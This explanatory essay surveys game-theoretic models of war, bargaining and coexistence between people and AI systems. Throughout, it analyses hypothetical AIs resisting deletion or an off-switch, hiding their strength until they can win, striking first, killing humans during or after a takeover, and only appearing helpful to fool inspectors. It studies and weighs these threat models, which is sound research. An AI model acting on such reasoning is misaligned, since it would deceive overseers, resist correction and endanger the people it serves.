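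Fearon also assumes that neither side would rather gamble for everything than accept a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average payoff. That may be wrong for an AI whose goal requires total control, such as ensuring that nobody ever builds a rival. The political scientist Robert Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that even then, both sides would do better to hold a lottery with the same odds as the war, because it would avoid the destruction. But the loser might refuse to honour the result. DiGiovanni's proposal that AIs simulate their wars has the same weakness when one side is human.

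### When neither side can measure the other

A deal can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose war would cost each side 0.1 of what they are dividing. If people think they would win with probability 0.6, they want at least 0.5. If the AIs think they would win with probability 0.7, they want at least 0.6. These demands add up to 1.1, but there is only 1 to divide. No deal is possible whenever the two estimates add up to more than 1 plus the costs to both sides, a total of 1.2 here.

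Two rational sides could in principle share what they know and agree on each side's odds of winning a war. Fearon argues that they don't because each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and each gets a better deal by exaggerating. Proving a strength can also destroy it. For example, if an AI showed that it could break into a military network, people could then repair the network.

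Goldstein expects this problem to be unusually bad between people and AIs. An AI's scores on multiple-choice tests don't translate into odds of winning a war. Nobody has fought AIs before, and weapons that kill people may do nothing to machines. Even developers can't work out an AI's plans from its internal workings, and its behaviour in tests may not carry over to new situations. People may also be overconfident, because many can't imagine AIs as anything but docile tools. Someone certain of victory would demand a share of at least 0.9, and no AI with a reasonable chance of winning would accept the rest.

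Most of these reasons support expecting uncertainty more than overconfidence on both sides. If both sides were cautious and underestimated their chances, they would find it easier to agree. But people's tendency to dismiss AIs would make war more likely, since it would lead them to reject terms they should accept.

Wars that start from misjudgement may also be short, because each side learns from the fighting how strong the other is. Powell reports in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that about a quarter of civil wars last ten years or more. By then the fighters know one another well, which Powell takes as a sign that long wars usually have some other cause.

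### When one side is losing ground

Two sides that agree on the odds may still fight if the odds are changing. Suppose that people's chance of winning is 0.6 now but, because the AIs are improving, will fall to 0.1 in the next period and stay there. Owning everything for ever is worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 per period, the present period accounts for 0.1 of that value and all later periods together for 0.9.

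If people fight now, they can expect 0.5, as before. If they keep the peace, the most the AIs can give them in this period is everything there is, which is worth 0.1. From the next period on, the AIs could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting, so they won't settle for less, and people will have 0.2 at most. By this reasoning, which follows Powell's, peace is worth no more to people than

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28,

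and they do better by fighting now.

Both sides would do better with a permanent split of 0.6 for people and 0.4 for the AIs than with war. But the AIs would have no reason to keep to the split once they were stronger, and people would know this in advance. The table shows how far people's chance of winning can fall before they should fight, given that fighting now is worth 0.5 to them.

| People's chance of winning later | The most that peace can be worth to them | Is a deal possible? |
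|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | No |

People could reason this way even if they didn't expect an attack. Fearon stresses that a declining side goes to war because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. Before the First World War, German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it push harder in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have held it to that once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany much more willing to risk war, though it probably didn't cause the war by itself.

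A slower decline is less dangerous. Suppose people's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.1 in ten steps of 0.05, and the AIs always offer just enough to prevent a war. In the first period, people could get 0.5 by fighting at once, or 0.45 by fighting one period later, which is worth 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405 today. So the AIs have to give them the difference, 0.095. They can do this because the period is worth 0.1 in total, and the amount they have to give is smaller in each later period.

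Under this peace, though, people's share falls from 95% of everything in the first period to half in the tenth. From the eleventh period on they get nothing, because their chance of winning a war is 0.1 and its cost is also 0.1. War is then worth nothing to them, and the AIs no longer have to give them anything to avoid it. To survive in this model, people must save or secure something lasting while they are still strong.

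Goldstein argues that AI progress is likely to be sudden, which makes it dangerous. Developers keep adding data and computing power, some abilities have appeared abruptly as models grew, and AIs that improve AIs could speed up progress further. An AI that expects people to attack before it becomes too strong may also strike first.

But AIs that are growing stronger gain by waiting. In the example, fighting is worth 0.3 to the AIs now and 0.8 one period later, so they have good reason to look harmless until then. People who underestimate the AIs won't start a preventive war, but they may not make concessions either. Goldstein's two main causes of war therefore partly offset each other, since people have a reason to strike early only if they see that the AIs are growing stronger.

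Powell acknowledges that the shifts in power needed for this kind of war look suspiciously large, because a side that is falling behind can usually spend more on weapons. People might similarly build up the AIs that stayed loyal to them. Powell also notes that outside help can make a deal easier by letting the growing side offer more at once. People and the AIs opposing them would have no obvious outsider to turn to.

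The growing side could also avoid war by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon notes that a rising state may have an incentive to do this so that others don't attack it. AIs could accept a limit on their own improvement, or an off-switch. Goldstein doubts that they would, because whoever wins such a concession also becomes stronger in every later negotiation. An AI that let people switch it off could no longer enforce the rest of the deal.

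The advantage of striking first could also rule out a deal. Suppose people would win with probability 0.7 if they struck first, perhaps by cutting power to data centres before the AIs had copied themselves elsewhere, but only 0.45 if the AIs struck first. If fighting would also lose each side a tenth of what is at stake, a surprise attack would be worth 0.6 to people and 0.45 to the AIs. These add up to more than 1, so no peaceful division could give both sides as much as they would expect from attacking first, and at least one of them would always be tempted to attack. Fearon doubts that this has caused many wars on its own, because the leaders of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. Between people and AIs the advantage might be larger, and neither side would have had years to get used to it.

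### Keeping a war limited

The number of deaths in a war depends heavily on whether both sides hold back. Goldstein illustrates this choice with invented payoffs. If both sides hold back, each gets 0.4, and if neither does, each gets 0.1. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

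Human armies have often managed this by respecting obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who called such boundaries *focal points*. They work best when they protect something on both sides, as when an army spares enemy cities partly so that the enemy will spare its own.

AIs may have no cities or civilians that people could spare in return for AIs sparing human ones. Any AI might be able to fight, and the data centres that people would want to attack may be in the middle of human cities. AIs also wouldn't suffer from a poisoned harvest or an epidemic.

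Fearon thinks a few states should be able to solve problems of pure coordination by talking, and AIs can talk. They would still need something to trade. Goldstein revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of a published "price list". The list could match each human city with a cluster of computers that people would destroy if the AIs destroyed the city. This would work only if the AIs couldn't easily copy themselves out of those computers.

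### Goldstein's conclusions and the objections

Goldstein concludes that there is a significant chance of war, even if both sides act rationally, but doesn't estimate the probability. To address the causes of war, Goldstein suggests that governments could invest in better tests of what AIs can do in a conflict, limit how fast AI improves, and stop AIs from improving other AIs. They could also design AIs to resemble people more closely, give them a territory such as Antarctica so that a war could stop at its border, or include them in democratic institutions, since democracies almost never fight one another. Goldstein also supports legal rights for AIs, because these would enable trade, which would give both sides more to lose from a war.

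Goldstein's online introduction to the argument, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, drew several objections. One reader doubted that AIs would stay close to human-level power as their abilities grew. If AIs pass from weak to overwhelming in a few months, people and AIs will have little time to fight or bargain as near-equals. That would make this kind of war less likely overall, but such a sudden shift in power would also give people a reason to attack early.

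Another reader doubted that humans and AIs would each form a united side. Goldstein replied that the argument requires only that one AI, or several acting together, have enough power to compete with states. This answers the objection about AIs but is less convincing about people, because competing governments may each hesitate to destroy their own AIs, and some people may side with the AIs.

Another objection was that an AI disaster might be like a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. The comparison doesn't fit the AIs Goldstein is writing about, which can plan and talk. But people might still face many separate AIs, none of which could make promises for the others, and bargaining would then fail for a simpler reason than any Goldstein gives.

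### Why weaker AIs might kill more people

A takeover could kill most people or almost nobody. Redwood Research thinks a higher death toll is more likely if the AIs are weaker, because weaker AIs would find it harder to be sure of winning without killing. Assuming that industrial expansion doesn't wipe out humanity, it guesses that the takeover would kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

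One reason, Christiano suggests, is that weak AIs might threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threats. If everyone believes a threat, it need not kill anyone. But people have good reason to doubt a weak AI, so it may have to destroy something to prove that it can, and if it backs down once, nobody will believe its next threat.

A failed takeover attempt could also kill many people. A patient AI with a poor chance of winning would wait until it was stronger. But an AI that expected its developers to replace it with a newer model might think that a 10% chance was the best it would ever have. If ten such AIs each made an attempt, nine would fail on average. Redwood Research points out that safety measures that only postponed a takeover could still prevent some of the deaths from failed attempts.

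Killing could also continue after the AIs had won, if their control was insecure. An AI that thought leaving people alive added one percentage point to its risk of losing power would spare them only if it valued their survival at more than 1% of everything it could own. An AI with secure control would need to value their survival at only a billionth of that total. Slight care could therefore save people once an AI was secure, but it would do little for them during the struggle. Redwood Research thinks only a strong preference, such as having human survival as one of the AI's main aims, could greatly reduce deaths at this stage.

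An AI in this position has a reason to kill the people who threaten it, or even most people, but a few thousand survivors in remote places could do it little harm.

Killing people would also set an AI back while it still needs them. It may rely on them to run power stations, make computer chips and repair machines, and it may have human supporters. An epidemic would kill its helpers along with its enemies. People also surrender only if they expect to live, so an AI that killed those who surrendered would make the others fight on. These drawbacks shrink as robots take over the work and fewer people remain to resist.

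### How hard it is to leave no survivors

In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, described the findings in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The three researchers examined whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change.

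They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads. They considered a pandemic a plausible threat, but a very difficult one to carry through. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Communities would also isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger, and the AI would have to reach every one. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles, but deliberately heating the planet far beyond that could.

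Vermeer describes extinction as very hard to bring about but not impossible, and says none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that could bring it about
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people, since it would have to finish the job after society had collapsed

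If any of these was missing, the attempt would fail. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to, but argues against halting AI development because people would lose its benefits.

The study gives good reason to think that a war would be more likely to cause mass death than extinction. Its claim that an AI would have to aim at extinction holds for deliberate attacks, but an AI could also kill everyone without that aim by building industry until the planet was too hot to live on. The researchers also looked at how known dangers could kill everyone, and a far more capable AI might find others. One commenter responded to this criticism by asking for an example of such a method. That's a fair request, but people's failure to think of a method is weak evidence that a much more capable system couldn't.

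### Who might intend the killing

RAND's researchers counted only disasters that kill everyone. The taxonomy by Critch and Tsimerman would also include a disaster with 800,000 survivors. They classify these disasters by who intended to kill, and illustrate each type with a fictional story.

| Who intends to kill | The story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots crowd out farming and pollute the land, and people starve |
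| States | Automated armies retaliate against one border violation after another until almost everyone is dead |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight governments, and one of them releases a disease |
| Individuals | A group that wants humanity gone attacks with the help of AI |
| AI systems | AIs win a war with human allies, then kill the allies too |

The five categories are meant to cover every case. Since an event could fit several of them, Critch and Tsimerman place it in the first that applies. An intention to kill some people is enough to make the event intentional, even if nobody wanted to kill almost everyone. They model this on the law of murder, under which someone who means to kill one person and also kills others is guilty of murdering them all.

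This differs from RAND's requirement that an AI seek extinction. In the story about states, each government intends only to defend its borders. In three of the five categories the intention lies with people, and AI does not take control in any of those three stories, so preventing a takeover would not by itself prevent such a war. Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities, and their stories illustrate the categories without showing that any is likely.

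### Surviving the war and surviving what follows

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), a reply to RAND from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies threats to human survival, argues that an AI could win without killing many people. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000 of the country's 9 million people. Conquerors usually need to show that resistance is hopeless, and they seldom kill everyone to do so. Extinction could come later, by any method and at any pace, because people who have lost control may never get it back.

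The Dutch example also shows that a quick surrender doesn't guarantee people's safety. The occupation that followed killed far more people than the invasion, including about three quarters of the country's Jews.

So people have to survive both the war and the AI's rule afterwards, and the chances multiply. To use invented numbers, if there is a 95% chance that some people survive the war and a 60% chance that an AI then lets them live, the chance of avoiding extinction is 57%. Most of RAND's obstacles matter only during the war. An AI that already rules doesn't have to hide its plans or persuade anyone to help, and it controls the physical systems. It still has to be able to manage without people, which mainly requires building enough robots.

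A weak AI may kill more people in the war than a strong one, but it also needs the survivors for longer. A strong AI may win with few deaths and then have no use for anyone, in which case people's survival depends more on what the AI wants than on how it won.

An AI that cared slightly about people might still kill billions of them to win the war, then protect the survivors once they no longer threatened its control.

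An indifferent AI could win a war with people's help and then kill its supporters. In a story by Critch and Tsimerman, more than a few percent but less than half of humanity accepts two AIs as its new government. A large part of humanity dies in the war that follows, and the AIs' supporters win. The AIs keep them comfortable and entertained, and many fall in love with AI companions. Meanwhile, the AIs secretly build enough robots to run the economy without people. The survivors don't notice because they no longer have the power to investigate. When the robots are ready, the AIs use living things, including the people who fought for them, as fuel and building material.

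## Peaceful coexistence while each side needs the other

People and AIs might share the world without either side ruling, as long as each gained more from the other's work than it could by winning a war. Goldstein supports legal rights for AIs for this reason. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib, a legal scholar at the University of Houston, and Goldstein propose that the law should let AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them, as companies already can.

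The proposal is meant for AIs of roughly human-level power, like those in Goldstein's argument about war. Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would make no difference to an AI that could easily overpower everyone.

### Why both sides would attack

Under present law, an AI is its developer's property. If an AI's goals overlap with the developer's by 40%, the developer will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, and courts and police would back the developer. The AI can't pursue its goals after deletion, so it has a reason to resist the developer, the courts and the police. The developer benefits from the shutdown, but everyone shares the danger if the AI fights back.

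Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between people and AIs, in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. For people, attacking means shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. For AIs, it means anything that would permanently stop people from pursuing their own goals. Both sides would aim for a permanent result, because a weakened opponent could strike back.

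| | AIs attack | AIs leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **People leave AIs alone** | People 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AIs hold back, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back too. If the AIs attack, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Either way, people do better by attacking, and the same is true for the AIs. So both attack and get 1,000 each, though they would each get 3,000 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the industrial race between two AIs.

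Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. The order assumes that a successful attacker takes over the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, that attacking is better than being caught off guard, and that a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. Unlike the bargaining model of war, the game doesn't let the two sides agree on a division. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce other games, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

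### Why protection from deletion is not enough

Threats of punishment would not change the AIs' choice, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to fear from a court. The law could instead forbid developers to delete AIs or rewrite their goals, but still let developers make AIs work. Salib and Goldstein suppose that if people then exploited the AIs and the AIs obeyed, people would get a payoff of 3,500 and the AIs 1,500. The AIs would obey because rebelling would get them only 1,000, and people would exploit them because leaving them alone would get people only 3,000.

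This peace is fragile. If an unopposed attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, exploitation would leave only 3,999 to divide. The AIs would need at least 1,000 to obey, and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploitation, so no split could satisfy both. The AIs would also have reason to doubt that the protection would last. Every gain for them would be a loss for people, and people who saw the AIs growing stronger would be tempted to strike early.

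### What contracts would change

A contract not to start a war would be worthless, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for some computing power to use as it likes. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side gains 3 when both keep such a deal. Without a court, a side that cheats gets 5 and its victim gets nothing, so neither side makes a deal. With a court that penalizes cheating, the cheat gets only 2.

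Each side gains only 3 from a deal, compared with 5,000 from a successful attack, but deals can be repeated until an attack ends them. After 1,667 deals each side has gained 5,001, more than a successful attack would have brought. The AIs need property rights to keep what they earn, and the right to sue so that nobody can extort it from them.

One weakness in the arithmetic is that Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, which they say would only raise the number of deals required. That is true only if the AI is patient. With a discount factor of δ from one deal to the next, an endless series of deals worth 3 each has a total value of 3 / (1 − δ), which exceeds the 5,000 from attacking only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999 the series is worth 3,000, and the AI does better by attacking. An AI that made thousands of deals a day could easily have a δ above the threshold, but one that made four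 deals a year would have to discount the future by less than a quarter of a percent a year.

The model also counts 5,000 as the attacker's total, including anything it earned from earlier deals. A real attacker could trade for years, keep its earnings and then attack. So only the trade an AI still expects restrains it, however many peaceful deals it has already made.

Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation needs a series of deals with no fixed end. If both sides knew the year in which human work would become useless, the AIs would plan to attack then. People would expect this and attack sooner, and the AIs would have a reason to attack sooner still, so the peace could collapse long before human work lost its value.

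Finally, each side has to trust the other. Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, a side that expects an attack should attack. If peaceful trade is worth 5,100 to an AI, it should trade only if it thinks the chance that people will attack is below 9%. If trade is worth 10,000, it can accept a chance of up to 83%. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant AIs rights while they are still weak. People could take everything that weak AIs produce, so giving up that option by granting them rights would show peaceful intentions.

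Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded, and an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But none of the groups in these studies could copy its own workers until it no longer needed workers from the other group.

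### Many players, and AIs that grow rich

The game treats all people as one player and all AIs as another. But a single company or government might attack an AI while everyone else was happy to trade with it, and a hostile AI would gain nothing from peaceful AIs' deals. Salib and Goldstein answer that the first AI the game applies to may be the only one for a while, and that copies with the same goals would act as one. A lone AI seems unlikely while several companies are competing to build these systems. Having many AIs could also make people safer, because those that owned property would want courts to survive and might help people restrain the others.

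A more serious objection is that rights could speed up the loss of control. An AI that earns money can buy more computing power, weapons and political influence. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would be harmful if they let a moderately powerful AI become so strong that it neither feared people nor gained from trading with them. They reply that war is practically certain without rights, so at worst rights would delay it.

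The case for AI rights is strongest for someone who thinks war is nearly unavoidable without them. For illustration, suppose war is certain without rights and people would win it half the time. With rights there is peace, unless the AIs outgrow their need for people, in which case people lose. Rights then improve people's chances only if the chance of the AIs outgrowing that need is below 50%. If war without rights were only 40% likely, people would lose 20% of the time, so rights would help only if that chance were below 20%.

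Salib and Goldstein would limit the danger by denying AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep secrets. AIs that bought weapons or political influence could lose their property. People might also build a system that would cripple advanced chip production if AIs took over. Losing those chips would harm AIs much more than people. Most of these measures depend on courts and police that can still catch and punish a wealthy AI.

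### Helping people as insurance

In Salib and Goldstein's account, AIs keep the peace because they calculate that peace benefits them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask whether AIs might come to help people without making such a calculation. Andrew Lo is a financial economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Chaoyi Zhao also works. Their paper, dated 18 November 2026, presents a mathematical theory with computer simulations and doesn't use data on how real AIs reproduce.

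The theory concerns *lineages*, groups of AI copies that share inherited behaviour, such as the copies of one model family. In each cycle of training and deployment, which lasts a few months to a year, every copy either uses all its resources to make more copies or gives up a fraction c of those resources to do something useful for people. Lineages that leave more copies become more common, as in natural selection.

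If nothing else were involved, helping would die out, because AI lineages that help humans grow more slowly. Their help makes humanity richer and better able to support AIs, but this doesn't preserve helping, since lineages that never help get the same benefit.

Copies of one model have the same weights (the numbers set during training) and often run in the same data centres, so one fault can stop them all. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. After a failure, people choose which copies to restore, and they may favour those that helped them.

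Let p be the chance of a shared failure in any cycle, and m the number of copies an unhelpful copy leaves in a normal cycle. People restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. If s = 1, people always tell the two apart, and if s = 1/2, they restore copies at random. A restored copy leaves h_H copies thanks to people, and every copy leaves h_A copies thanks to the lineage's ability to repair itself.

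| | Copies left after a normal cycle | Average copies left after a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Copy that helps people | m(1 − c) | s × h_H + h_A |
| Copy that only copies itself | m | (1 − s) × h_H + h_A |

Growth compounds from cycle to cycle, so one disastrous cycle can undo many good ones. In the long run, the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth does best. It gives up some growth in normal cycles to lose less in bad ones, much as a household pays for fire insurance.

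Suppose failures occur in 5% of cycles, helping uses a tenth of a copy's resources, people judge perfectly which copies are helpful, and AIs can't repair themselves. A lineage that never helps might double every cycle, but the first failure wipes it out, and it has about a 0.6% chance of avoiding failure for 100 cycles. If every copy helps, the lineage grows by a factor of 1.8 per cycle. The best lineage has half its copies helping, so it grows by a factor of 1.9 in normal cycles and still has helpful copies for people to restore after a failure.

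### The two thresholds

If people offer nothing except repairs, the share of copies that help in the most successful lineage is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1),

where any result below 0 counts as 0 and any result above 1 counts as 1. The term p/c is the value of the insurance, which is higher when failures are common and helping is cheap. The next term is what the lineage loses by helping when people also restore copies that never helped. The last term reflects the AIs' ability to repair themselves, which makes people's repairs less valuable.

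Selection favours some help only if people judge accurately enough. The accuracy s has to be above

s_min = [(1 − p)c(1 + h_A/h_H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p].

The AIs must also be poor enough at repairing themselves. Their own capacity as a fraction of people's, h_A/h_H, has to be below

h_max = (2s − 1)p / [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s).

The table works these out for failures in 2% of cycles and help that uses a tenth of a copy's resources.

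| How often people restore the right copies (s) | Share of copies that help if AIs can't repair themselves | Self-repair, as a share of people's capacity, at which help stops |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 95% | 15% | 13% |
| 90% | 8% | 6% |
| 85% | None | Help never pays |

In this example, helping people stops being worthwhile for the AIs when people get more than about one case in seven wrong. Even if people never make a mistake, it stops being worthwhile once the AIs can do a fifth as much repair work as people can. The AIs would still rely on people for most repairs at that point, so they could lose the incentive to help long before they became independent.

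Repairs work better if people also give helpful copies extra resources in normal cycles. B is the value of those resources as a fraction of what a copy normally produces. If (2s − 1)B is at least c, selection favours copies that always help, however well AIs can repair themselves. With 90% accuracy and help that uses a tenth of a copy's resources, B has to be at least 12.5%. This arrangement is close to the trade that Salib and Goldstein recommend, and it lasts only while people have something that AIs can use.

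### How selection can undo the arrangement

AIs may gradually stop needing repairs from people. In one version of the model, a lineage can spend resources on repairing itself instead of on helping. A unit of resources spent on helping brings in (2s − 1)h_H/c of extra repairs, while the return on self-repair depends on technology. Selection favours whichever brings in more repairs, so as technology improves, help drops abruptly to zero once self-repair has the higher return. Growth in the number of AIs can have a similar effect if people can do only a limited amount of repair work, because each copy's share shrinks.

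People may also stop judging carefully which AIs helped. Doing so takes effort, and if everyone benefits equally from helpful AIs, people who skip it do better than those who don't. Lo and Zhao treat careful judgement as an inherited trait that selection eliminates. This is a crude picture of human behaviour, since governments can pay inspectors, but free riding is a real problem.

People can also get AIs to help by penalizing those that don't. Lo and Zhao consider limits on how much unhelpful AIs may copy themselves, enforced by inspectors who sometimes make mistakes. In their example, AIs do best by helping only if the penalty cuts copying by between about 12% and 56%. If the penalty is milder, AIs do better by copying themselves and accepting the penalty. If it is harsher, the inspectors' mistakes hurt helpful AIs so much that AIs do better by only appearing helpful.

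### Some help, but too little

Selection rewards the amount of help that is best for a lineage's own growth, and people may need more than that. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful copies raise the growth rate of the human population, unhelpful ones lower it, and both effects get stronger as AIs become more numerous relative to people. When AIs are numerous enough to outweigh everything else, the human population shrinks unless the share of helpful copies is at least

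harm / (harm + benefit),

where harm is the effect of one unhelpful copy and benefit is that of one helpful copy. If an unhelpful copy does half as much harm as a helpful one does good, at least a third of copies have to help.

If the AIs in the earlier example, where people judge perfectly, have 5% of people's repair capacity, selection favours help from about 15% of copies, less than half of what people need. If AIs can also grow faster than people without people repairing them, the human population falls towards zero. No lineage does better by preventing this, because a lineage that helped more would grow more slowly than its rivals, while all of them would benefit from people's survival.

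To see how demanding the conditions are, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered plausible. They assumed that AIs couldn't repair themselves, which makes help more likely. Selection produced enough help in only 2.4% of the combinations. When people also rewarded helpful AIs with an extra 20% in normal cycles, the share rose to 36%. These figures are not probabilities of survival, because nobody knows the true values. They also depend on the ranges chosen, and Lo and Zhao could raise the first figure to 99.7% by choosing more favourable ones.

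### Why AIs that can't repair themselves don't wipe people out

The result changes if AIs have no way to restore themselves. As the human population falls, people can make fewer repairs. The next shared failure destroys more of the AIs, the harm they do declines, and the human population can grow again. Lo and Zhao prove that in this case the human population does not shrink to zero, even when AIs give too little help. In one simulation, the human population fell, the AI population collapsed, and the human population recovered until AIs became numerous again.

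This protection is weaker than it sounds. The proof rules out a permanent decline to zero but allows the human population to fall very low. The simulations can't show extinction because neither population can reach exactly zero in them. A real population that fell to a few hundred might die out before the AIs' next failure. A great many people could also die before the protection worked, because it depends on their decline disabling the AIs.

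When AIs can repair themselves, luck may decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, with different random failures. People's ability to carry out repairs rose with their numbers, so a growing human population made helping people more valuable to AIs. In 52% of the runs, help reached the level people needed within ten human generations. In one of these runs, the AIs had suffered five failures in the first human generation, while in a run where help fell short, they had suffered only one and had multiplied too quickly.

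### What the theory assumes

Several of Lo and Zhao's assumptions matter a good deal:

- Copies in a lineage choose independently whether to help, but fail together. If they all acted alike, a lineage would have to help always or never. With failures in 5% of cycles, help that uses a tenth of a copy's resources and perfect judgement, independent copies stop helping when self-repair reaches 53% of people's capacity. Copies that act as one stop at 16%.
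- New copies inherit the tendency to help, and the AI population adopts the most successful share at once. In simulations where it adjusted gradually, this could take 12 to 45 human generations, so an early habit of helping might last for centuries.
- AIs don't reason about their situation. Clever ones might help until they could manage alone, or influence the people who judge them.
- The effects of AIs on human numbers are assumed. They don't come from a model of food, work or wages.
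- Every threshold depends on how often shared failures happen, which nobody has measured.

Of Lo and Zhao's assumptions, independence fits least well with Salib and Goldstein's account, in which copies with identical goals act as a single player. If copies do act that way, Lo and Zhao's insurance is harder to sustain than their main model implies.

### Butler's conjecture

The hope that machines will be kind to people because they need them is much older than computers. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to "treat us kindly" because they would need people to exist, just as people need animals. In the text reprinted in *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement With Other Early Essays*, he adds that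 machines can't eat people the way people eat sheep, and that they will need people's help to reproduce.

Butler's comparison with livestock is less comforting than he suggested. People depend on sheep but decide how many live and when each one dies, so that dependence protects the flock more than any one sheep. Salib and Goldstein point out that factory farming is legal and common even though the animals can suffer. In Lo and Zhao's model, an AI's dependence on people in general isn't enough to make it help them, because it gains from helping only if people withhold something from AIs that don't help.

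Butler expected the dependence to last only until machines developed reproductive organs of their own, in a passage that The Marginalian (2022) reprints. He didn't rely on the machines' kindness in the meantime, and his letter calls for people to destroy every machine, as Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* notes.

### How long AIs would need people

Salib and Goldstein think that AIs could need human work for longer than most people expect. They suggest that people might remain better at some tasks, such as delicate manual work, but doubt that this advantage will last very long. Their evidence for the advantage includes slow laundry-folding robots from 2022 and 2024, and robots have improved since.

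After that, comparative advantage could still make people's work worth buying. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to find prime numbers. It could maintain its own computers better than people can, but any computing power it used to control repair robots would be unavailable for finding primes. So it might offer people something in exchange for doing the repairs, perhaps a vaccine formula.

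Coexistence based on mutual need works only if AIs are short of something that people don't need. People can live without advanced chips, so an AI that is short of chips may gain by hiring people. An AI that is short of energy has no reason to hire people, because they use energy too and the AI would do the same work with less. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a more powerful AI might solve its energy shortage, for example with fusion. But it could also build more chip factories, and it would then be short of energy again.

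Lo and Zhao's thresholds suggest that AIs that help people in return for repairs could stop helping long before they stop depending on people. In the example with failures in 2% of cycles, AIs would stop gaining from helping while people still had five times the AIs' repair capacity. Trade could last longer, but only while each side expected it to continue.

People may also grow more dependent on AIs during this period. Lo and Zhao consider a case in which people who keep up the skills to manage without AI are less productive than those who rely on it. In that case, fewer people keep up those skills as AI failures become rarer. People would then find it harder to refuse to repair an unhelpful AI, and that refusal is what gives AIs a reason to help.

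An AI could also need some people without needing everyone. If it depended on ten million technicians to run power stations and chip factories, it would not need the other 99.9% of humanity for that work. It might not have to pay the technicians either, if it could force them to do it.

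## An AI that lives off human production

An AI that can take whatever people make still has to decide how much to leave them. If it takes everything, people have no reason to make more than they need to stay alive, so the AI will have less to take the next year.

The economist Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that this would restrain even an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. Thompson imagines an AI that wants to make paperclips and needs zinc that people own. In the first version, people can punish the AI for stealing. In later versions they can only flee to a rival AI, or can't escape at all, and in the bleakest the AI has just one chance to take from them. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), welcomed an earlier version of the paper as a rare serious model of the danger,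 but added that no single paper is the final word.

### When people can punish the AI or flee

While people can still punish theft, the AI chooses whether to buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can take the zinc back and punish the AI, for example by limiting its electricity or computing power. They will do this only if they would lose less by doing it than from the theft. Suppose they would lose 10 units from the theft. If they would lose 6 by punishing the AI, they will do it, and an AI that expects this will buy the zinc. If they would lose 15, they will put up with the theft, so the AI will steal.

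People would therefore lose whatever isn't worth defending, much as societies tolerate some crime because perfect policing costs too much. But the game ends after a single theft. An AI that could steal repeatedly might take everything a little at a time, unless people were willing to punish each theft to deter the next, even when doing so left them worse off than letting it go.

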